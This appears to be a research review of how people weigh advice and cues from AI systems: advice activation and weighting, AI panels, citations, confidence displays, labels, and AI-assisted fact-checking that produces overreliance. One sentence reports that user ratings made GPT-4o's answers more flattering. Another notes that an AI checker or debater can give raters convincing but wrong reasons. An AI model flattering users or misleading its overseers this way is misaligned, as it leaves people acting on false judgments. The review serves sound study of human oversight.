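Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if It Comes from AI?* that people respond to advice in two steps. They first decide whether to use it at all (activation), and then how far to move their own judgment toward it (integration). Someone who uses half of the advice they see, and moves 60% of the way toward it when they do, gives advice an average weight of 0.3.

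The researchers recruited more than 1,100 crowdworkers. In the main experiments, people identified the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, sarcasm in online posts, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one option to certainty in the other, saw advice, and answered again. The advice came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, with some random changes. Half saw it labelled as coming from an AI, and half as coming from people. The researchers told both groups that it was 80% accurate.

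Vodrahalli and colleagues counted a person as using the advice if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length.

| Task | Who participants thought would do better | Used "human" advice | Used "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Cities | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Sarcasm | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Income | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |

People used the same advice more often when it was labeled as coming from the source they expected to be better. Among those who changed their answers, the size of the change did not differ significantly between labels. Each standard deviation of stronger belief in the source raised the odds of using the advice by about 28% but had practically no effect on the size of the change. People who were more confident in their first answer changed it less often and by a smaller amount.

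Part of this pattern could appear even if everyone averaged their first answer with the advice. On a 100-point slider, someone who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 moves 3 points when it is 10 points away. That is below the threshold, so the researchers would record that the person had ignored the advice. If the advice were 20 points away, the same person would move 6 points and count as having used it. Confident advice is often further from the first answer, which might be one reason people appeared to use it more often.

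The effect of beliefs was also less stable than the main results suggest. In a variation with the paintings, the researchers described the same advice as 65%, 80% or 95% accurate. Believing in the source made people more likely to use its advice only in the 80% group. In the 95% group, the estimated effect was about as large but in the opposite direction.

The researchers also tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion and received advice from a real AI model that was right 83.3% of the time. The dermatologists used the advice in about 30% of cases, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human, and their accuracy rose from 68% to 74% in both groups. More experienced dermatologists used the advice less often, but experience had no significant effect on how far they shifted their judgments. Even these experts could have gained a good deal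 more from the advice, which was much more accurate than their final decisions.

A later test supports the division into two stages but not the claim that the source matters only in the first. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), 87 students in Osaka estimated what percentage of each of 30 news articles a human had written. GPT-2, an early language model, had written the rest. The students then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own. The participants relied more on GPT-4, although its estimates were about as accurate as the other students' (off by an average of 27.9 and 28.1 points, respectively).

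Fu and Hanaki modelled both whether people used advice and how much weight they gave it, correcting for the fact that researchers can observe the weight only when people use the advice. The source of the advice and people's prior beliefs about that source affected both decisions. A larger gap between the advice and people's first estimates made them more likely to use the advice but reduced the weight they gave it when they did.

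The first of these effects may be partly mechanical, because someone who already nearly agrees with an adviser has little reason to change their answer. The second looks like doubt about the adviser, which Love and colleagues rarely found. The tasks could explain the difference. People have some reason to trust a surprising answer from a bot that has just been within 1.5 points of the truth many times in a row, but a single estimate about an unfamiliar article comes with no such record.

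### Seven advisers, one at a time

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how much accuracy people lose by weighing advice badly. In two experiments, 89 people judged the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving and said how confident they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, made a final decision and were shown the correct answer. An answer counted as accurate if it was within 10 degrees of the true direction. Each person worked with seven advisers in turn, for 54 trials each.

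The researchers based each adviser on the participant's own results. One matched the participant in every respect. Two differed in accuracy, one 20 percentage points above the participant and the other 20 points below. Two more were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident and the other 20 points less. Of the last two, one was usually more confident when it was right, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

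The advisers were about as accurate as the participants on average, so a sensible person would have given their advice an average weight of about 0.5. Participants gave it an average weight of 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. Fu and Hanaki report that a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues also found that people on average give advice substantially less than equal weight.

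For each trial, Zonca and colleagues calculated the best final decision a person could have made from everything they had seen so far. In the first experiment, advice raised people's accuracy from 42% to 51% on average. With the more accurate adviser, they gained 16 percentage points but were 6 points less accurate than the adviser and 12 points below the best possible decisions. They were 8 points below the best possible decisions with the adviser whose confidence was informative, and 4 points below with the adviser that matched them. With the less accurate adviser, they did about as well as possible.

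The arithmetic of averaging helps explain why good advisers led to the largest losses. If a person and an adviser both have a typical error of 10 degrees and their errors are unrelated, weighting them equally reduces the error to 7.1 degrees, and a weight of 0.36 on the advice still reduces it to 7.3. If the adviser's typical error is only 5 degrees, the best weight on the advice is 0.8, which gives an error of 4.5 degrees, while a weight of 0.4 gives 6.3. The participants' average weight on the advice stayed below 0.5 even for the more accurate adviser.

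People adjusted to the advisers, but by the wrong amounts. According to the fitted model, they gave about 6 points more weight to an adviser who was 20 points more accurate than they were, when the best adjustment was roughly 17. They also gave about 6 points more weight to an adviser who was 20 points more confident on average but no more accurate. When people felt unsure, they relied more on the advice, by close to the best amount, but they paid much too little attention to whether the adviser was unsure.

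One possible reason is that people hadn't worked out how good each adviser was. So in the second experiment, the researchers showed participants a screen before each block that compared their accuracy and confidence with the adviser's, along with a graph of how informative each one's confidence was. This hardly helped, as the shortfall with the more accurate adviser was 10 points instead of 12, and overall people were no closer to the best weights. Displaying an AI's accuracy may leave most of this problem unsolved, though the participants were judging dots, and nobody told them how to use the numbers.

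People differed widely in how much advice helped them. The one-third of participants whose weights were closest to the best ones gained 13 points of accuracy from advice. The one-third whose weights were furthest from the best ones gained at most 2 points from most advisers and lost 4 with the less accurate one. People whose confidence was a better guide to their accuracy also used advice better.

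### Human and AI advisers together

Overseers may see a colleague's opinion beside a machine's. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) estimated how much weight people gave to each, and to what they knew independently. In the first study, 60 laypeople played an assistant doctor choosing between two illnesses. A nurse told them one symptom, which the researchers called private information, and they saw diagnoses from one to three human or AI clinicians. The symptom and each clinician were 66.7% accurate, and the clinicians' information was independent. For each of 52 cases, participants made a diagnosis and reported how confident they were in it.

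Independent evidence about a yes-or-no question should be combined by multiplying odds, so the researchers expressed each source's weight in log odds, where 1 is the correct weight. The weights don't have to add up to 1. The symptom had a weight of 1.41, human clinicians 1.00 and AI clinicians 0.87.

Suppose the symptom points to appendicitis, but a human clinician and an AI clinician both diagnose the other illness. The correct probability of appendicitis is 33%, but the fitted weights give 42%. If the symptom contradicts only a single AI clinician, the correct probability is 50%, and the fitted weights give 59%.

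The participants got the private information from a nurse in the story rather than forming it themselves. People might favour their own view because they know the reasons behind it, but that can't explain this result. Perhaps a symptom seems more solid than someone else's diagnosis.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the extra weight participants gave to human clinicians to social influence, since the human and AI clinicians were equally accurate. They acknowledge that participants may not have believed this. If participants thought human doctors were right more often, the difference would reflect credibility rather than a desire to agree with humans.

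The study's results are some evidence against averaging, although it wasn't a test of that model. When the evidence justified 89% confidence in one illness, participants' average confidence was 80%. If they had taken each source's 66.7% at face value and averaged, their confidence could never have exceeded 66.7%. They must either have gone beyond averaging or have treated single sources as stronger than the instructions said.

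In the second study, 50 people saw one human clinician against three AI clinicians, or the reverse, and a bar chart showed how accurate each source was. The weights all fell, to 0.72 for the symptom and 0.30 for both human and AI clinicians. In one case, three AI clinicians with 65% accuracy diagnosed one illness, while a human clinician and the symptom, both 55% accurate, pointed to the other. The AI clinicians' diagnosis had an 81% chance of being right, but the fitted weights imply confidence of only 59%. As the justified confidence in the likelier illness rose from 56% to 99%, people's average confidence rose only from 62% to 68%.

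Participants took the advisers' accuracy into account, not just their number. They followed the three advisers about 75% of the time when the majority was more accurate than the lone adviser, and about 32% of the time when it was less accurate. Siding with one good adviser can be right, because three independent advisers who are each 55% accurate and agree justify odds of 1.8 to 1, while one who is 70% accurate justifies 2.3 to 1.

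The preference for humans disappeared in this study. The accuracy figures on every screen may have drawn attention away from who gave the advice, or the harder task may have led people to discount all the advice. The two studies differed in their participants and in several other ways, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

### Panels of AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each of the 260 participants in the main study made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each AI was a simple decision tree with exactly 70% accuracy, and a language model turned the tree's reasons into a short explanation. Participants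 made a first prediction, read the AIs' predictions one after another and then made a final prediction.

In two of the tasks, advice from three AIs helped people more than advice from one. Final accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. In the reoffending task, the number of AIs made no significant difference. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

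What the AIs agreed on mattered more than how many there were. When a participant's first answer differed from the majority's in a panel of five, they switched to the majority's answer at the following rates:

| Task | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

People also often gave up correct answers when a panel unanimously disagreed with them. In the income task, participants who were right at first kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three panel members disagreed, compared with 60% when two did. The corresponding figures were 42% and 75% in the reoffending task, and 32% and 65% in the dating task.

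Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that one dissenting AI reduces the pressure to conform. The difference between unanimous panels and those with a single dissenter was significant for reoffending and dating, but not for income. However, dissent arose when the decision trees disagreed rather than being assigned at random, and the trees probably disagreed more often on difficult cases. People may have switched less on those cases because the majority was less reliable there, or because something else about the case made them hesitate.

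It is also unclear how much of the effect was pressure. Following a unanimous panel can be reasonable because agreement is stronger evidence, although these AIs all learned from the same data and probably shared some errors. Participants reported feeling little pressure, averaging between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. Some participants still described pressure in their comments, and one wrote of feeling obliged to go along with the majority.

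With another 88 participants, the researchers gave the three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone, which might increase social pressure. People switched no more often than before. An experiment could separate social pressure from evidence by showing everyone the same answer and the same AI verdicts, but telling some people that the verdicts are independent and others that they are copies of one another. If the copies swayed people as much as the independent verdicts did, the extra influence of a majority would have little to do with the evidence it provides.

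## Which features of an AI answer people weigh most

An AI answer carries many cues besides the opinions of other advisers, such as links, a confidence level, supporting facts, other users' ratings and a label naming its author. Most experiments change one of these cues and measure how much people's ratings change. This measures the cue's effect, which isn't the same as its weight, because even a heavily weighted cue has little effect if it supports what people already think. Researchers can use these experiments to rank cues by effect, but can learn much less from them about weight.

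### Nine answers from Google

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several cues on the same answers. They collected Google's AI search responses to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccinations. In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults read all nine responses and rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each was. The trust score is the average of these five ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

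Each participant belonged to one of six groups of about 800 people. The comparison group saw the plain text and knew that an AI had written it. Three other groups each saw the same text with one addition, which was either references, coloured highlighting, or a line giving the percentage of users who had found such information helpful. A fifth group first read a general explanation of how Google's AI search works, including its weaknesses. The last group saw the text in the format of an ordinary search result and read that AI had not created it.

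| What the group saw | Difference in trust from the plain AI answer |
|---|---|
| References | +0.091 |
| Highlighting | −0.157 |
| Other users' ratings | +0.018 |
| General explanation | −0.011 |
| Ordinary search format, "not AI" | +0.043 |

These effects are small. The gain from references is 1.5% of the scale's range. They are also less certain than the main analysis suggests, because it didn't account for each person giving nine ratings. In a second test, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce such differences. The effect of highlighting remained clearly significant, the effect of references was only just significant (p = 0.03), and the effect of the ordinary search format was no longer significant (p = 0.27).

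The average effect of other users' ratings was near zero because high and low ratings affected trust in opposite directions. Each person shown these ratings saw a high percentage (65–95%) beside some answers and a low one (5–35%) beside others, and trust was 0.213 points lower with the low percentages. If people saw both about equally often, high percentages raised trust by roughly 0.12 points compared with the plain answer, and low ones reduced it by roughly 0.09.

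The percentages were random, so the best weight for them was zero. Real user ratings probably have some validity, but they also measure how pleasing an answer is. OpenAI learned this when thumbs-up clicks helped make GPT-4o's answers more flattering.

### Links that people rarely open

For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral prepared a second version with one bad reference. The link was broken in five of these versions and opened an irrelevant page in the other two. Each person in the reference group saw three of them. People trusted these versions 0.021 points less than answers whose references were all valid, a difference that was not statistically significant.

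Participants apparently opened few of the links. References added about one click for every three answers and six seconds of reading per answer. To someone who doesn't open the links, a bad reference looks the same as a good one and so has the same scale value. Even participants who opened a link may have picked one that worked.

The other two answers already had faulty references when the researchers collected them. Google's AI listed higher government spending and lower taxes as ways to fight inflation, although they are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. The references still significantly raised trust in this answer, although references made no significant difference on six of the nine topics.

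In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw the same number of citations with every answer, either none, one or five. Some people got citations that a web search had found for the answer, and others got citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

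Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. If every citation had added as much as the first, five would have raised trust by about 1.9 points instead of 0.44. Trust would level off like this if people average the cues they see, because further cues with the same value soon stop making a difference. But participants may also have seen a row of five small numerals as a single cue.

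A relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points and a random one by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a sample of this size can't reliably distinguish a gain of 0.13 from chance. The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain. People moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address, for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. If those answers alone accounted for the gap of 0.27, their ratings would need to drop by about 2.7 points. Yet answers whose random citations people checked still received an average rating of 7.55. Some of the gap may be chance, since the analysis treated ten ratings by one person as independent.

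Both experiments paired citations with answers regardless of answer quality, so the presence of a citation had no validity as a sign of a good answer. In everyday use, its validity depends on whether right answers have citations more often than wrong ones. If a chatbot attaches links to everything, the presence of a link doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, though the linked page may be very useful to someone who reads it. Sohn, Hong and Park cite an estimate in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't support the answer they accompany.

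In Li and Aral's experiment, references had a larger effect on people without a college degree, people who worked outside the technology industry, and Democrats (compared with Republicans). These groups also trusted AI search less in general. If people average the signals, this pattern can arise even when every group gives references the same weight. Suppose references have a value of 80 and a relative weight of 10% for everyone. A person who would otherwise rate an answer at 40 moves up 4 points, while someone who would rate it at 60 moves up 2. This explanation doesn't fit every group, because frequent AI users trusted AI more than others did but responded to references about as much. With this many subgroups, some differences may also be due to chance.

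### Highlighted and spoken confidence

The coloured highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment resembled an automated check more than a confidence level. Participants read that green meant Google had found content similar to the statement, and that orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers added the colours by hand, marking statements with valid references green and claims that other web pages contradicted orange.

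Some answers had orange marks on doubtful statements and a second colour on supported ones, while others had only the orange marks. People trusted the orange-only versions 0.338 points less, the largest effect of any cue in the experiment. The doubtful statements were the same in both versions, so the whole difference came from showing or hiding the support for the other statements.

Li and Aral's averages suggest that highlighting does not reduce trust when some of it is green, although they conclude that it does. If people saw the two-colour and orange-only versions about equally often, answers with both colours scored about the same as plain answers, and orange-only answers scored about 0.33 lower. We would expect this if people averaged the green and orange statements. But each person saw both versions, so they may also have taken the absence of green as a warning.

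The colours reflected real evidence, so people were right to respond to them. We can't tell whether people responded too strongly or too weakly, because the researchers didn't measure how good each answer was. Highlighting also made people spend about five seconds less on each answer. The answers had no links for people to follow if the orange marks prompted them to check a doubtful claim.

An AI can also express confidence through its tone. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* describes an experiment with 304 Americans. Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response and set the slider again. The AI hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", made its point neutrally, or used emphatic words such as "undoubtedly".

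People moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Compared with a hedged tone, a neutral tone also roughly doubled the odds that people would reverse their view, while an emphatic tone had no significant effect. Emphasis may make a claim sound stronger but its source less credible. The experiment can't show whether people gave emphatic responses a lower scale value or less weight.

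The AI was right about every factual claim, whatever its tone. Its hedging in this task therefore didn't indicate that an answer was more likely to be wrong, and people who relied less on hedged answers were discounting correct information. With a real chatbot, they would be right to do so if it hedged more often when it was wrong.

In their experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence displays and source icons had a small effect on first impressions, but this disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The confidence displays included the words "high" or "low", a percentage (85% or 30%) and a more prominent speech bubble. The source icons appeared with or without a sentence expressing confidence. The questions concerned gardening, mathematics or medicine, and people were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

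These small effects may understate how much people use an AI's stated confidence. Several of the chatbot users Warren and colleagues interviewed used it to decide how much checking to do themselves. A low percentage could therefore change someone's final judgment by prompting them to check a source, even if it barely affected their immediate rating. An experiment without outside information would not detect this effect.

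### Detail and explanations

The responses in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* also varied in detail. The short versions had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while the long versions had at least two of each. When the AI hedged, the long versions moved people about 3.7 points further towards its position than the short ones did, and more than doubled people's odds of reversing their view.

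Because citations, facts and statistics increased together, we can't tell which of them persuaded people. It is also unclear how well they indicate a good answer. Two true facts are usually better evidence than one, but an AI can invent a statistic as easily as it can report one. In the factual task, the long and short versions led to the same correct answer, so detail did not help people tell good answers from bad ones.

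An explanation can tell people how well the evidence supports an answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed pairs of AI answers to 21 crowd workers. The better answer in each pair drew on relevant documents, while the other drew on partly relevant ones or only on what the model had learned in training. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again.

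Some explanations listed the supporting passages, some linked each statement to its source, and others indicated whether the answer left out important aspects of the topic. The explanation of a weak answer could be blunt, for example that the answer had no traceable origin. Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. By contrast, the general explanation in Li and Aral's experiment had no effect on average, perhaps because it gave people no way to tell one answer from another.

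The explanations were always truthful, so they deserved a lot of weight, but in 135 of the 300 comparisons the workers did not favour the better answer. Their comments show that they often preferred an answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. It seems reasonable that some dismissed sources as unnecessary for subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best.

Six workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result is less solid than it might seem from the total. The workers also made their second choice immediately after the first, so they could easily have guessed that the explanations were supposed to change their minds. Truthful explanations are also the best case, because an AI checker or debater can give a rater a convincing but wrong reason.

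### Human and AI labels

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice just because it is traditional. Humans wrote all the comments with AI help, but the labels participants saw, if any, depended on their group. At the end, participants rated how much they trusted the commenter, also from 1 to 5.

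| Label | Trust in the commenter | Logic rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI help | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human help | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| None | 2.83 | 2.40 |

People trusted the commenter about as little without a label as with an AI label, so the human label seems to have raised trust more than the AI label lowered it. Participants who saw no label may have assumed that an AI was involved. The labels were unrelated to the quality of the comments, so they deserved no weight.

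Other experiments have found smaller effects. In Li and Aral's experiment, telling people that AI had not created the text made no clear difference to trust, but made them somewhat more willing to share the answer with a friend. Ptaszek and Metzger's *Equally Credible?* (2026) found that people considered news articles about equally credible with a human or an AI label, but considered social media posts slightly more credible with a human label.

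A label that also names a profession may matter more. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 Americans health advice attributed to a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Average credibility on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.53 for the nurse's advice, 3.21 for ChatGPT's and 3.13 for the AI nurse's, so describing the AI as a medical specialist did not make its advice more credible.

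People who were more sceptical of doctors and medicine tended to consider the nurse labelled as AI more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the nurse labelled as human slightly less trustworthy (−0.13).

The table below expresses the effects as a percentage of the distance from the bottom of each scale to the top.

| Comparison | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI label | Nahar and colleagues | 19% |
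| Nurse or AI nurse | Landrum and colleagues | 10% |
| Green and orange marks, or orange only | Li and Aral | 5.6% |
| Neutral or hedged tone | *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* | 5.0% |
| Relevant citations or none | Ding and colleagues | 4.4% |
| More or less detail | *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* | 3.7% |
| High or low ratings from other users | Li and Aral | 3.6% |
| References or none | Li and Aral | 1.5% |
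| "Not AI" or AI | Li and Aral | 0.7% |

Labels appear at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, so a cue's position depends at least as much on the experiment as on the cue. Nahar and colleagues showed people the same label 32 times and then asked how much they trusted the commenter, and a label naming the author bears directly on that. Li and Aral asked about the text itself. Only comparisons within a single experiment are reasonably fair. In Li and Aral's experiment, low ratings from other users lowered trust about as much as references raised it, and orange marks without green ones lowered it more.

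### When two cues vary together

Overseers usually see several cues at once, and the effect of one may depend on another. The experiment on tone and detail found no significant interaction between them, either in how far people moved towards the AI or in how often they reversed their view. The two effects roughly added up, as the effects of misspellings and capitals did on the health forum. As in the forum experiment, this doesn't rule out that people averaged the cues, because every response had some tone and some level of detail.

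Landrum and colleagues independently varied the source of the health advice and how well it matched common expectations. For example, people expect advice for high cholesterol to recommend less saturated fat, but the surprising version recommended full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates. The researchers considered both versions accurate, so people had no good reason to trust the surprising one less.

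On average, participants rated the credibility of expected advice at 3.46 and surprising advice at 3.12, a difference almost as large as the one between the nurse and the AI nurse. When they said whether the patient should follow the advice, expectations mattered more than the source. People's own beliefs about health may therefore affect how they judge an answer at least as much as its source does.

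The effect of matching expectations did not differ significantly by source (p = 0.45). In the used-car experiments, by contrast, a more expert source's estimate had more influence on the judgment. If the nurse's expertise had worked the same way, the gap in credibility ratings between expected and surprising advice should have been wider when the advice came from her. One possible reason is that participants rated the credibility of the advice itself, so the word "nurse" may have counted as separate evidence instead of changing how much weight they gave to what she said.

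The effect of matching expectations did depend on risk. Surprising advice lost 0.20 points of credibility in the cholesterol example, but 0.48 points when a patient with chest discomfort was told it was probably acid reflux and not a heart attack. It makes sense to demand more evidence before staying away from a hospital. However, each level of risk had only one scenario, so something else about the two scenarios could explain the difference.

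Nahar and colleagues found a much stronger interaction, in which the label's effect depended on the comment's logic. A human label raised the ratings only of comments that contained a fallacy. Comments with sound logic got similar ratings whatever their label, averaging 3.84.

Relative-weight averaging could produce this result. Suppose a human label has a scale value of 3.84, the same as a sound comment. Adding it to a sound comment changes nothing, just as the friend's expertise made no difference when the friend's estimate of a car equalled the book price. Adding it to a comment rated 2.40 pulls the rating up. To reach 3.35, the label would need a relative weight of

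(3.35 − 2.40) / (3.84 − 2.40) = 0.66.

Another explanation is that people read less carefully when they believed a human had written the comments. Those who saw either of the labels that put the human first spent about 25 minutes on the task, compared with 28 minutes for the others. They may have missed some of the fallacies, which would mean the label changed how they valued the comments, not how they combined the cues. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by adding some outstanding comments. If people average the cues, a human label should lower the ratings of these comments, because the label has a lower value than the comments do. Careless reading gives no obvious reason for such a drop.

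Careless reading would also help explain why Landrum and colleagues found no such interaction. A hurried reader can miss a subtle fallacy but will probably notice advice to eat more full-fat dairy.

In a pilot study in Seoul, Sohn and colleagues independently varied citations and verbal uncertainty, two cues that often appear together in a chatbot's answer. Six people answered quiz questions with help from ChatGPT, which was wrong half the time. Each of its answers came with a citation that either matched the content or was unrelated to it, and some answers began with "I'm not sure". Participants could open the source before they accepted or rejected the answer.

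| Citation | Accepted with "I'm not sure" | Accepted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the answer | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Did not match | 50.0% | 60.0% |

The researchers report that uncertainty reduced acceptance more when the citation didn't match. Each percentage comes from 60 answers, so uncertainty reduced the number of accepted answers by four when the citation matched and by six when it didn't. The claimed interaction is therefore a difference of two answers out of 240, and the researchers report no significance test for it.

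In the pilot, participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that expressed uncertainty and 30% of the others. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of the answers with matching citations and 16% of those with mismatched ones. If a larger study finds the same pattern, the main benefit of expressing uncertainty could be that it leads people to look at better evidence.

But the figures don't fit together well. Combined with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that participants accepted about 99% of the unchecked answers with mismatched citations and only about 62% of those with matching ones, though someone who hadn't opened the source had little way of telling them apart. Averaging the rates across people might explain part of this gap, but with only six participants, the results are best treated as a reason to run a proper experiment.

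### The missing factorial experiment

None of these designs can show how much weight people give each cue. Li and Aral gave each cue to a different group, so nobody saw references and highlighting together. The experiment on tone and detail crossed its cues but never left one out. In Norman Anderson's full factorial method, the same person judges every combination of several cues, including combinations with one or more missing. No one appears to have applied this method to AI answers, but the literature is large and growing quickly, so such a study may exist.

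An experiment could vary three cues: the answer's stated confidence (55%, 75%, 95% or none), its cited source (weak, strong or none), and the result of an automated check of the answer (pass, fail or not run). That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Rating each combination five times would take 180 answers, or about an hour at 20 seconds per answer. Estimating precisely how much people weigh each cue would probably take 15 ratings per combination, spread over several sessions.

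The answers should be about facts that few people know. Each rater should see a different pairing of answers and cues, so that differences between the answers average out. Raters would give the probability, from 0 to 100, that each answer is right. The researchers would then fit adding and averaging models to each person's ratings separately, because group averages can mislead.

To test whether the weights match the cues' validity, the experiment would also need a training phase like the one in Birnbaum's card task. Raters would judge several hundred other answers and learn after each one whether it was right. The researchers could arrange, for example, that the checker passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while stated confidence is only slightly higher for right answers. Raters would then judge the 36 combinations without feedback. Knowing how informative each cue had been,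 the researchers could calculate the correct probability for every combination and compare it with the ratings.

A second group could train with a checker that is right only 60% of the time. Stated confidence would be equally informative for both groups. It should influence the second group more than the first if people average the signals by relative weight, but not if they add them.

Raters' own knowledge is harder to vary, but researchers could do it by having raters study short texts a few days before the experiment. The texts would support some of the answers, contradict others and not mention the rest. Some of the raters' memories would be hazy by the time of the experiment, like the rater's memory of 1859 in the Suez example, and a quiz at the end could measure how well they remember each fact.

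Such an experiment would not need thousands of people. Forty raters judging 180 answers each would produce 7,200 ratings, about a sixth as many as Li and Aral collected.

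## What happens when raters get AI help that may be wrong

A company can give its raters a second AI that checks the first one's answers. The rater sees the answer, the second AI's verdict and the evidence for it, and any of these may conflict. If the verdict is wrong and the rater accepts it, researchers call this overreliance.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how much of an assistant's output raters should see. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority decision counted as the correct answer. Online workers without fact-checking training then judged whether the sentences were accurate, and could search the web while doing so.

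The assistant, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into claims, searches the web and picks out word-for-word quotes as evidence. It then explains whether the evidence supports each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. The assistant's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, so it lies between 50% and 100%.

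### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The assistant's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help and 80.6% for the majority of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority of raters. Using the majority's verdict for these sentences and the assistant's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

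The overall gain is only 1.6 points because few sentences were doubtful. People did 10.8 points better on the doubtful sentences, but these made up only 14.6% of the total. The gain may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same sentences to choose the 62% cut-off and to measure the gain.

This kind of routing works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and if people do better in those cases. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on questions from eight sources, including science problems, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence in its right and wrong answers was too similar to identify those questions. The AI was GPT-5-mini,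 which is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model would probably leave even fewer mistakes that ordinary people could correct.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two opposing arguments. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. Figures marked "about" are estimated from the study's regression results and overall averages. All the displays with evidence also included the search results.

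| What raters saw | All doubtful sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | about 71% | about 65% |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 78% | about 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
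| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | about 69% | about 58% |

Raters were significantly more accurate overall than with no help only when they saw evidence alone, without reasoning or a verdict. The researchers defined overreliance as significantly lower accuracy than with no help on sentences where the AI was wrong. They found it when raters saw the verdict with the confidence level, with the evidence and reasoning, or with the confidence level, evidence and reasoning together. The verdict alone also seemed to lower accuracy on these sentences, but the drop was not significant.

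The table also shows how each display changed raters' agreement with the AI. Because the researchers reduced every rating to accurate or inaccurate, a rater who misjudged a sentence when the AI was also wrong had generally agreed with the AI. Showing evidence, reasoning and a verdict raised agreement from 71% to 86% when the AI was right, and from about 39% to 55% when it was wrong. Raters moved about as far towards wrong verdicts as towards right ones. Showing only the evidence raised agreement by 8 points when the AI was right and lowered it slightly when the AI was wrong.

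Evidence may have this advantage because an AI can find good quotes and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The researchers sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the quotes were misleading, so the 64.0% doesn't show how raters would cope with misleading ones.

Showing raters the assistant's low confidence didn't prevent overreliance. The assistant's confidence was 62% or lower on all 280 sentences, and the researchers told raters to read the percentage as the chance that the verdict was right. Raters should have given these verdicts little weight.

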